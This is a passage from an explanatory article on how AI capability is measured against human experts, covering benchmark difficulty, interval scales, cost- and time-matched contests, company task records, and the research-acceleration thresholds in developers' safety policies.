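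The researchers sorted the tasks by how long they expected a skilled person to take and by the average partial credit that five AI models earned. They called a task hard for agents if that average was below 30% of the available credit.

| Expected human time | Tasks that were hard for agents |
|---|---|
| Over 2 hours | 76.3% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 57.4% |
| Under 30 minutes | 44.4% |

Longer tasks were generally harder for agents, but many short ones were hard too, and only 11.1% of the short tasks were easy for them. One reason is that the agents work from occasional screenshots. In a travel-booking task, an advertisement moves around the screen, and a person closes it without thinking. An agent sees the close button in a screenshot and decides to click it, but by then the button has moved. Closing the advertisement takes a person a second or two, so human time can't be used to measure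 how hard this step is for an agent.

The figure for short tasks is very uncertain. The percentages are consistent with 29 of 38 long tasks, 35 of 61 medium ones and 4 of 9 short ones, in which case one task more or less would change the short-task figure by 11 points. The result also depends on the cut-offs, and *OSWORLD 2.0* describes those for agents as illustrative. Newer models have since overtaken those tested, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. A newer agent that watched the screen continuously might find the moving advertisement trivial, which would lower the task's difficulty for AI without changing how long it takes a human.

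### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

People often use these measures to say that AI progress is speeding up or that one system is twice as capable as another. A rise of 10 points one year and 20 the next means progress has sped up only if a point represents the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale. A scale with this property is called an *interval scale*. Celsius is an example, because going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase in temperature as going from 20 to 30. Lewis argues that no current measure of AI capability is an interval scale.

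His argument depends on two links, one from a test score to the trait the test measures and one from that trait to what people care about. Both links can be loose if we only want to know who is better. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4. Nobody would conclude that the first person is 50% better, because that would require both links to be almost exact.

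In Epoch's index, the assumed curve determines how many units an improvement in score counts for. On a benchmark with a discrimination of 1, improving from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and improving from 27% to 88% counts as three. A different curve might fit the scores equally well but give different distances. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem because replacing the scores with rankings gives almost the same results, with a correlation of about 0.97.

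He is more worried that the tests change along with the models. The index appears to rise faster from 2024, when companies began to release models that reason at length. Many new benchmarks in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time. He estimates that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have about 1.5 times the discrimination of earlier ones.

Liu and colleagues estimated discrimination at 3.92 for METR's tasks and 1.10 for GDPval. When a model's ability rises from half a unit below a task's difficulty to half a unit above it, its chance of success rises from 12% to 88% on a METR task, but only from 37% to 63% on a GDPval task. Epoch's formula corrects for such differences, but only if every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape. If the shapes differ, some of the apparent acceleration may come from the tests. METR's suite similarly combines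 single-step tasks with longer ones, so its trend may have sped up for the same reason. Lewis calls the evidence for this explanation far from conclusive.

Lewis argues that time horizons have this problem too, even though an hour is a fixed unit, because the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder for them. Equal steps in time are therefore not equal steps in difficulty. METR's corrected 50% horizons are 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the 426 minutes between the two consecutive versions would be a greater advance than the whole history of AI up to Opus 4.5, which Lewis finds absurd. The logarithm of the horizon rises roughly linearly with the share of METR's tasks that a model completes, and each additional 6 percentage points corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon.

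One reply is that hours have real value, since the jump from 293 to 719 minutes may well be worth more to a company that pays by the hour than all the earlier gains. Lewis accepts that the numbers can be read either way and that the choice is partly a matter of taste. But such a company is measuring the value of work rather than capability.

Another reply uses the Rasch model, which assumes that all tasks have the same discrimination. If they did, one unit of ability would multiply the odds of success by the same amount on every task, so ability would be on an interval scale. Lewis agrees, but says the scale would measure how well a system answers the test questions, which may differ from how good it is at the skill behind them. By his account, Epoch goes further and treats its index as linear in capability, or at least in "impressiveness". He answers that the index is linear in capability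 only because Epoch has defined capability that way.

These objections seriously weaken claims such as "twice as capable" and charts that supposedly show acceleration, but they weaken claims about thresholds much less. Testing whether a program plans nine weekday rounds in ten correctly requires a fair sample of rounds and a rule for judging them, but not an interval scale. Stretching a scale also doesn't change when a system passed a given point on it. Forecasts are more vulnerable because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on another, and the forecaster has to choose which line to extend.

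### Profiles in place of one number

Systems with the same total score can also have different strengths, which a single number doesn't show. On *OSWORLD 2.0*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both earned about 49% of the available credit. GPT-5.5 did better on tasks that required visual and spatial precision, scoring 51.2% against 43.9%. Opus 4.7 did better on tasks that required recognising when to ask the user a question, scoring 52.0% against 43.1%, though there were only six such tasks.

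The differences between people and AI are probably larger. Lewis suggests that one general factor summarises human abilities fairly well because human brains are similar, and that the same holds among language models. He expects the two factors to match poorly, which would explain why AI systems seem so uneven by human standards. A *profile*, which scores each ability separately, can show this unevenness.

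*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) draws on a theory of human intelligence to divide intelligence into ten broad areas, including reasoning, memory and perception, and adapts tests that psychologists use on people. Each area counts for 10% of the total score, and 100% represents the abilities of a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with a particular weakness in storing long-term memories.

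The ten separate scores are more informative than their sum. A system could reach 90% by being slightly weak in every area, or by having full marks in nine areas and no long-term memory. The second system might be excellent in an hour-long consultation but useless as a long-term employee. Weighting the areas equally is also a choice, since no experiment can show that memory should count exactly as much as mathematics.

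*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) starts from the tasks instead. The researchers wrote 18 rubrics for rating how much a question demands of different kinds of reasoning, knowledge and other abilities. They used the results of 15 language models on 63 tasks to work out what level of each demand a model can usually handle. They could then use a new question's ratings to predict whether the model would answer it correctly. These predictions were better than those of methods that learned directly from the text of the questions, especially on unfamiliar benchmarks.

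The second approach would be more useful for the parcel firm. A dispatcher could rate tomorrow's round for the local knowledge and planning it needs, then compare the ratings with the program's profile. A score of 57% on a test of general intelligence wouldn't help with that decision. But ratings work only if the rubrics include the demand that causes the failure, and a rubric for reasoning wouldn't cover an advertisement that moves between screenshots.

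Neither profile shows by itself whether a system has surpassed experts, because a well-educated adult is a much lower standard than a radiologist, and Zhou and colleagues' ability scores come from language models. To compare a system with radiologists, a hospital would have to have radiologists answer the same questions and calculate their profiles too.

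## Direct contests with experts at matched time, cost and team size

A hospital that wants to know whether an AI system has surpassed its radiologists can give both the same scans and compare the results. This comparison needs no formula for difficulty and no curve relating human time to AI success, but the result depends on which radiologists take part and what each side is allowed to use.

### Who counts as an expert

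Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI", rank systems by the share of people they outperform:

| Level | Required performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
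| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Comparing a system with "skilled" adults can set a low bar. For English writing, Morris and colleagues would compare it with all adults who are literate and fluent in English. Few of them write for a living, so a system could reach the Expert level and still write worse than a typical journalist.

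The choice of reference group can greatly change a percentile. Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, 40 of them dispatchers, and a program plans rounds better than 20 of the dispatchers and everyone else. It is at the 50th percentile of dispatchers but the 98th percentile of the town. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind framework, uses a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which is more like the whole town. This suits its aim of comparing systems with people in general, but a 99th-percentile score on that scale isn't evidence of professional skill.

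The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* sets a much stricter standard for AGI. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Morris's "Expert AGI" also uses the 90th percentile but requires the system to reach it only on most cognitive tasks. The institute fixes the professionals' performance at its 2025 level, so the standard doesn't change as people start using better AI.

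Most contests involve too few experts to measure high percentiles of human performance. The best of three randomly chosen experts is, on average, at the 75th percentile of the profession. An evaluator needs 29 randomly chosen experts to be 95% sure of including at least one from the top tenth, and 299 to be as sure of including one from the top hundredth. Burnell and colleagues avoid using the best human score as a standard because its uncertainty is hard to estimate.

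In 2025, Kevin Wei and colleagues published a checklist for designing and reporting human baselines and used it to review 115 of them. They concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support many claims of superhuman performance. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, developers should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and how their test conditions differed from the AI's. Developers should also state whether they chose their performance thresholds before or after running the test. A report on a badly flawed test can still meet the standard, but it lets readers see the flaws. To interpret the doctors' score in the first MAI-DxO study, for example, readers need to know that the doctors were not allowed to use textbooks.

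### Budgets that change the winner

In 2024, RE-Bench showed that whether AI agents outperform human experts can depend on the time allowed. It gave agents and more than 60 experts the same seven machine learning research problems. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. The experts were narrowly ahead with eight hours, and scored twice as high as the best agent with 32 hours spread over several attempts. The contest matched time but not cost, and its agents are long out of date.

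METR (2026) measures this crossing point as the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which spending on people and spending on an AI agent buy the same improvement. Below that budget the agent yields more improvement for the money, and above it people do.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight graphics processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 38 contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. An earlier METR note credits AI agents with four of the recent records. *Aster* (2026) reports that its agent, one of those credited, cut the time from 96.8 seconds to 95.2.

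To calculate the cost of human work, METR interviewed two leading contributors and asked a language model to estimate the effort behind each record. METR settled on about 16 hours of work for each 1% reduction in training time. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. It then had six AI models work on the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds, with a budget of up to $10,000 each for running the model and renting processors.

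The horizons ranged from $0 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8. The two models at zero scored that because their apparent gains disappeared when METR timed their programs again. At the human rate, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of work, which produces a speed-up of about 1.3%, or just over a second. Opus 4.8 achieved the same speed-up for that money, but people would have achieved a larger one than Opus 4.8 on a bigger budget.

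Running an agent twice doesn't double its gain, even if the agent beats a person who has $1,000 to spend. METR explains this by comparing the work to picking apples. The agent quickly picks the apples on the low branches, which are all it can reach, so a second run has none left to pick. People work more slowly but can also reach higher branches. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise interprets the result as a sign that agents exhaust the easy improvements after a few thousand dollars.

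The horizon depends heavily on the price of human progress, which METR admits is very uncertain:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the human cost changes Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold, and at the lowest human cost GPT-5.5 has a longer horizon than Opus 4.8. The $14,400 figure is also more than the maximum budget for a run, so it relies on the assumption that the agent would have made no more progress beyond that budget.

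There are good reasons to think that $2,500 is too low. One contributor mentioned about 500 hours of thinking and talking about ideas over the year, which his estimates for individual records left out. That is a large omission when METR puts the work of all 38 contributors at about 1,650 hours. The language model's estimates provide little independent support, because METR multiplied them by 1.58 to match what the contributors had said. The agents also had to pay for their experiments, which made up 70% to 90% of most runs' cost, while the human figure counts only labour. (The two contributors had spent just $3,000 to $4,000 each on processors across all their records.)

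Other choices made the agents look better. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes that accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He called one of GPT-5.5's changes the "coolest one" but described most of the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that the test left out newer models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, so the $3,300 isn't a limit on what agents can do now.

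Cost seems to matter much less on METR's time-horizon tasks. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, divided the cost of successful AI runs by the cost of paying a person to do the same task, and found that longer tasks didn't have higher ratios than shorter ones. Even with AI spending limited to 1/32 of the human cost, horizons doubled about every three months. These tasks have a fixed standard of success, so an agent can stop once it meets that standard. In the speedrun there is always a faster program to look for, which gives people time to catch up.

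AI agents can cost far less than human experts when a task has a definite answer. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) reports that an agent's attempts at 54 security-contest challenges cost $109, compared with $17,218 for human labour. The researchers were testing their own system. They concluded that it matched human speed but not human strategic reasoning.

### Research with equal computing time

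In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) matched the two sides more closely on eight machine learning research tasks. They recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Experts and AI models both had up to 120 hours, including at most 40 hours on one graphics processor. Both sides described experiments to the same AI programmer, which wrote the code, ran the experiments and reported the results, so the contest tested which side chose better experiments and learned more from them. The experts could not use AI to choose experiments or interpret the results, but they were paid to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand.

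The main score is a *compute multiplier*. If a model takes 20 processor-hours to match the result an expert reached in 40, its multiplier is 2. If it uses all 40 hours and only matches what the expert had after 10, its multiplier is 0.25.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This means it needed less than half as much processor time as the experts, though the true advantage could be small. The comparison favored the experts, because Jaffe and Sherburn used the best expert attempt at each task but averaged the model's runs. But only about three experts attempted each task, so the best of them was not necessarily outstanding.

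The figure is also partly indirect. A model gets no credit for exceeding the experts' final score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare the newest models with an earlier one, Opus 5.0, and convert the result using Opus 5.0's multiplier against the experts.

The models' speed has improved faster than the quality of their final results. Since December 2025, the best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months. Their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. A claim that AI research ability is doubling every three months therefore refers to how quickly models reach a given result, not how good their final results are.

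The experts were still better at telling real improvements from noise. The strongest of them first measured how much scores varied when they repeated an experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. An AI judge found no component new to the literature in any official submission, whether by a model or a person.

These tasks give a clear score after every experiment, which real research often does not. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts did not attempt this version, and their results might have fallen too.

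Cost was not matched. An average run cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123, mostly salary, for an expert. For the price of one expert run, a laboratory could run Opus 5.5 about 32 times and keep the best result. How much that would help depends on how much the runs differ.

### Many attempts against one expert

Suppose a program solves a task 10% of the time. If its attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability 0.9^*n*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

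1 − 0.9^*n*

A program that succeeds 10% of the time has about a 90% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 22 independent attempts. A program that succeeds 1% of the time needs 230 attempts to reach the same chance. Running many cheap copies can therefore make up for low ability, but somebody has to pick out the correct answer. The next table shows the chance of ending up with a correct answer after 22 attempts.

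| Situation | Chance of delivering a correct answer |
|---|---|
| Attempts are independent, and a checker always recognises a correct answer | 90% |
| The same, but the checker also accepts 5% of wrong answers, and the user takes the first accepted one | 67% |
| Attempts are independent, but nobody can tell which answers are correct | 10% |
| The program always solves one task in ten and never solves the others | 10% |

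In the second row, unlimited attempts can't raise the chance of a correct answer above 69%. For every 100 answers the program produces, the checker accepts 10 correct ones and 4.5 wrong ones, and more attempts don't change that ratio. A formal proof or a program with thorough tests may come close to the first row. A legal opinion is closer to the third row, unless a lawyer reads all 22 versions, which may take longer than writing one opinion.

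Nguyen and Fithian found that real systems tend to solve a given task either every time or never, so their behavior partly matches the last row. The calculation that assumes independent attempts is therefore often far too optimistic.

One long attempt may work better than several short ones on the same budget. *Infrathon* (2026), a benchmark in which agents speed up the software that runs AI models, compared one long run with the best of two or four shorter runs that used the same total processor time. The long run won 9 of 12 comparisons, including all four on whole systems. Short runs did about as well on small, self-contained pieces of code. GPT-6 Astra did better with one long run on all six tasks, but Claude Opus 5.5 on only three.

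Like RE-Bench, *Infrathon* found that the winner can depend on the time allowed, though in *Infrathon* the lead changed between AI systems. On three tasks, one system led halfway through the allowed time and another led at the end.

A group of experts can also make several attempts. If each of 22 dispatchers has an independent 10% chance of solving a difficult round, the chance that at least one of them solves it is also about 90%. An evaluator who compares a program's best attempt out of 22 with a single dispatcher's attempt is therefore measuring the number of attempts as well as ability.

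Contests between large expert teams and equally large groups of agents are rare. In the NanoGPT speedrun, an example of a large human group, ten of the 38 contributors produced 90% of the total speed-up, so expanding a team of the best ten to all 38 would have added little. But the contributors also built on each other's records and discussed ideas, which independent copies of an agent don't do. The agents in METR's test each worked alone, so the test is a poor guide to what a group of them could achieve and can't support a claim of Ngo's (*t*,*n*) type, about beating *n* people who work together.

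### Mathematics and programming contests

Competitions match time more strictly than most AI tests. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that a system had solved five of them within those limits and without internet access. The reported score of 35 out of 42 was enough for a gold medal, though a few contestants got full marks. The contestants are among the world's best school pupils in mathematics, so the result puts the systems well above most people at olympiad problems but doesn't show how they compare with research mathematicians.

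At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, teams of three students shared a computer for five hours. The best team solved 11 of the 12 problems. OpenAI's system solved all 12 under the same time limit, and Google DeepMind's solved 10. The one-computer rule did not limit the AI companies' hardware. The comparison also did not match cost, and without knowing how many attempts a system made internally, nobody can tell how much of its score came from ability and how much from scale.

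FrontierMath is a more advanced test, with problems that can take specialists hours or days. In 2025 Epoch AI, which runs it, invited about 40 people, including strong mathematics students and subject experts, to a competition at MIT. They formed eight teams, and each had four and a half hours and internet access to work on 23 problems. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%. Counting every problem solved by at least one team, the teams together solved 35%.

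o4-mini beat the average team but lost to the eight teams combined, so whether it won depends on how the teams are scored. Using the combined score of 35% means assuming that someone can recognise the one correct answer among eight, and it gives the people eight attempts to the model's one.

AI systems have since scored well above all these human results on FrontierMath. But those results are weak evidence of how hard the problems are for specialists. A team of five that divided the problems equally would have had less than one person-hour for each, and its members would have faced many outside their own fields. Beating such a team is good evidence of speed and breadth. To show that a system can solve problems that experts can't, an evaluator would have to give each problem to specialists in its area for days or weeks.

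### Finished work judged by professionals

Most professional work has no definite answer, unlike contest problems, so evaluators ask other professionals to judge it. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) used 220 tasks that experienced professionals had already done, such as writing a legal brief or preparing a sales presentation. Graders from the same occupation compared the professionals' work with the AI's without knowing which was which. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, giving nine comparisons per task.

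In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting 71% for GPT-5.2. The models could search the web and run code, but the test did not match their time or cost to the professionals'. Each task also came with complete instructions and files, whereas professionals spend much of their day finding out what the client wants.

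A win rate leaves out the time someone spends checking the AI system's output. *GDPval* therefore also estimates how much time an expert saves by trying a model first and doing the job herself if the result isn't good enough. Suppose a report takes her seven hours to write and an AI version takes an hour and a half to check. If half the AI versions are good enough, she spends an average of 1.5 + 0.5 × 7 = 5 hours per report and saves two. If only one in five is good enough, she spends 7.1 hours, slightly more than if she hadn't used the model. Trying the model first saves time only if its success rate is higher than the checking time divided by the working time, which is about 21% here.

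The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published in October 2025, produced much worse results for AI than GDPval. Its 240 projects came from freelancers and included video games, architectural plans and animations. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent met this standard on six projects (2.5%). Again, the test did not match the agents and freelancers on time or cost.

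The kind of work probably explains most of the gap between nearly 50% and 2.5%. Progress can't explain it, because these agents date from the same few months as the first GDPval models. Many GDPval tasks end in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, which language models handle well. A playable game or an animation combines many files, and a single file that doesn't open can make the whole delivery worthless.

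The experts increasingly work with AI. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) had two people per task build AI agents for business jobs such as banking support and compliance. They had about four hours and could use a programming assistant that ran on Claude Opus 4.8. An agent running on the same model did the same tasks alone and scored below the stronger of the two people on most of them.

The scoring makes it hard to tell whether this result is a defeat for the agent. Even if the agent and the people were equally good, at least one of two people would beat a typical agent run 75% of the time. But the benchmark averaged three successful agent runs and left out failed ones, which favours the agent. Overall, neither side was consistently ahead. The test still addresses whether a person adds anything to the AI system she already uses, which contests with unaided experts can't show.

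## Records from real work and thresholds in developers' safety policies

AI companies have begun to publish records of how often their agents complete tasks that employees assign during ordinary work. These tasks include the vague requests and broken tools that benchmarks usually leave out. But no expert does the same tasks for comparison, so somebody has to estimate how long they would have taken a person and judge whether the agent succeeded.

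### OpenAI's records

In September 2026, OpenAI published success rates for its researchers' requests from January to July. It sorted the requests by the estimated time a person would need, and an AI agent classified the outcomes. The figures exclude requests with uncertain outcomes. If 40 out of 100 requests succeeded, 40 failed and 20 were unclear, the reported success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

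Tasks in those records could count as successes even if a person helped, and more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. In a November update, OpenAI reported how often agents finished tasks on their own. The last two rows of the next table give rough time horizons for the same months. They come from fitting METR's formula to the two success rates above them, treating the task-length bands as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

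| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these figures, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is within the range of METR's benchmark trends. The 80% horizon hardly grew, because the fitted curve became flatter. The 80% horizon also lies far below two hours, a range in which this calculation has no data. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes.

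Success varied more between kinds of work than between these two lengths. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run, 35% of those to launch one, and 25% of those to write code for running finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also reports success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments used to train and test models.

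The overall rate therefore depends on what researchers ask for. If half of a researcher's requests concern monitoring and half concern code for running models, the agents succeed 52% of the time. If monitoring rises to three-quarters of the requests, the same agents succeed about 66% of the time. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement since March may come from such changes, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). This is plausible because the September records show that technical help and monitoring were among the uses that had grown notably since January.

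### Benchmark estimates 33 and 41 times as long

In November 2026, Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, compared company records with what benchmarks would predict. He put the 80% horizon at 16 minutes inside OpenAI and about nine minutes inside Google. The Google figure comes from a chart that Google DeepMind released with its Gemini 4 Argon model. (The 16 minutes in the table match Naam's figure only by coincidence, since his includes an upward adjustment.)

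To get the benchmark estimates, Naam used a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. The estimates were roughly nine hours, which is 33 times OpenAI's figure, and six hours, which is 41 times Google's. The task lengths in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, were more than 100 times too long by the same comparison.

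Part of the gap may come from whose working time each side uses. METR's times come from newcomers to a project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on METR's own software. Naam accepts that an expert in the field may be up to ten times as fast. If the companies' estimates describe such experts, a tenfold correction would shrink the gaps to factors of about 3.3 and 4.1, and METR's largest ratio, 18, would shrink them to about 1.8 and 2.3.

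However, OpenAI's September post describes task length only as the time a human would take. The estimates may be for a competent engineer seeing the code for the first time, in which case familiarity with the code would explain none of the gap. OpenAI could settle this by timing some of its researchers and some newcomers on a sample of the recorded tasks.

Ambiguous requests are a weaker explanation for the OpenAI gap, because Naam had already raised that company's horizon to allow for unclear or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. Whether that adjustment is appropriate depends on how the horizon will be used. It makes sense to exclude requests nobody could fulfil when measuring an agent's ability, but a manager deciding how much work to hand over would want to count vague requests, because an experienced colleague would often know what she meant or ask her.

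Researchers' choices about what to delegate could raise or lower the success rate. Researchers may give agents mainly the jobs they expect to go well, which makes the agents look better than they would on a random sample. As agents improve, researchers may also hand over harder jobs of the same estimated length, so the success rate could stay flat even as the agents become much more useful.

Scoring also differs, since programs score most METR tasks, while OpenAI used a classifier to assess what happened. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. The real horizon is even shorter than Naam's figure if the classifier misses such mistakes, but longer if it counts a job as failed because the researcher changed her mind.

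The benchmark estimates are also uncertain because they come from converting one score into another, not from timing people on the newest models' tasks. An error of five index points would double or halve the gap.

Differences in familiarity and a few smaller errors could therefore explain most of a 33-fold gap, but they don't so easily explain why it would grow. If experts are always ten times as fast as newcomers, both horizons should double at the same rate. Naam found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trends predict. The March and October rates support his claim of a widening gap at 80% but not at 50%, where the implied horizon kept pace with some of METR's trends. His claim therefore applies to reliable work, and changes in what researchers delegate could undermine it.

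A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If their horizon doubled every four months, company agents would reach the benchmark figure 20 months late, a short delay for anyone planning a decade ahead. But if their 80% horizon keeps growing as slowly as the table implies, the delay will be many years.

### Thresholds for AI research

Some developers' safety policies include a threshold for how much AI helps to develop better AI, because AI could speed up its own improvement and leave less time to find and fix dangerous behaviour. A company can test whether a model can write a computer virus by asking it to write one, but to find out whether AI has doubled the speed of research, the company has to compare its actual progress with what it would have achieved without AI.

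OpenAI's goal of an "automated research intern" does not involve that comparison. In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal, which it defined as a system that works under human direction and can do clearly specified research work, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The definition does not specify a success rate or limit how much help people may give. If the October success rates kept falling along the same curve for longer tasks, agents would complete about 17% of 24-hour tasks on their own. Whether that qualifies them as interns depends on how often an intern has to succeed. OpenAI hopes to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

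The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if its effect, compared with what researchers had in 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The Critical level concerns models capable of "recursively self improving" (quoted in Buntz, 2025, *OpenAI framework*). A model can reach this level by, for example, causing a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months.

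OpenAI's November report includes a survey question that closely matches the standard for the High level. According to Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. This is some evidence that the newest model meets the standard. But the sample is small, and the researchers may have preferred the model because it is available at any hour and they feel comfortable asking it basic questions, even if the engineer would contribute more to the research.

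In another question, researchers said what share of their team's headcount they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40%. If 60 people with agents are worth as much as 100 without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive, which is a large effect but far below the fivefold speed in the Critical level.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The March 2025 version explained this as two years of average growth in one year, measured by the effective compute of the world's most capable model. Effective compute combines the computation used for training with improvements in algorithms. Anthropic estimated that it grew an average of 35-fold a year between early 2018 and early 2024, so the threshold was about 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold growth in one year. By 2026, the company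 was discussing whether AI had doubled the pace of its own progress.

### Estimates of Anthropic's acceleration

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a less confident private version. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also called a speedup above two plausible.

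METR read both versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed what it called the company's early warning threshold. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had concluded that a survey of the company's staff provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions.

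The next table lists the main published estimates in order. The estimates use different data, so comparing them doesn't show whether progress sped up between August and November.

| Source | Estimated speed relative to earlier progress |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's August risk report, public version | Below 2 |
| The same report, private version | Just below 2, possibly above |
| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private version | 1.97 |
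| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 |
| METR's investigation, November | About 1.9 |

A system card is the report a company publishes about a model's abilities and risks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who gives the figure from the Opus 5.5 card, points out that the card appeared only about six weeks before METR's report. The card's "at least 1.5" is consistent with METR's 1.9, but a lower limit is less useful for a threshold of two, because the true speed could be above or below two.

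### How METR measured it

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an investigation inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

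The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the company's models had gained points on it 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. After considering its other evidence, METR concluded that progress was probably about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

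The estimate includes models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 because it includes these models. An outsider who uses only public models therefore can't reproduce the result, and can't easily tell whether a few strong new models have made the recent trend look steeper than it will turn out to be.

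METR's analytical choices had an even larger effect. The acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across reasonable methods, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that this drop may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with the leading models. A company that starts behind can copy known techniques, so its pace may fall once it is in front.

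The index also covers only tasks that a program or a language model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, Chan and Huamani report METR's caveat that progress may not have accelerated on messier work. This limitation matters because the company records showed much weaker performance on real tasks than benchmarks imply. The claim "twice as fast" assumes that the index is an interval scale, which nobody has shown.

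### How much of the acceleration came from AI

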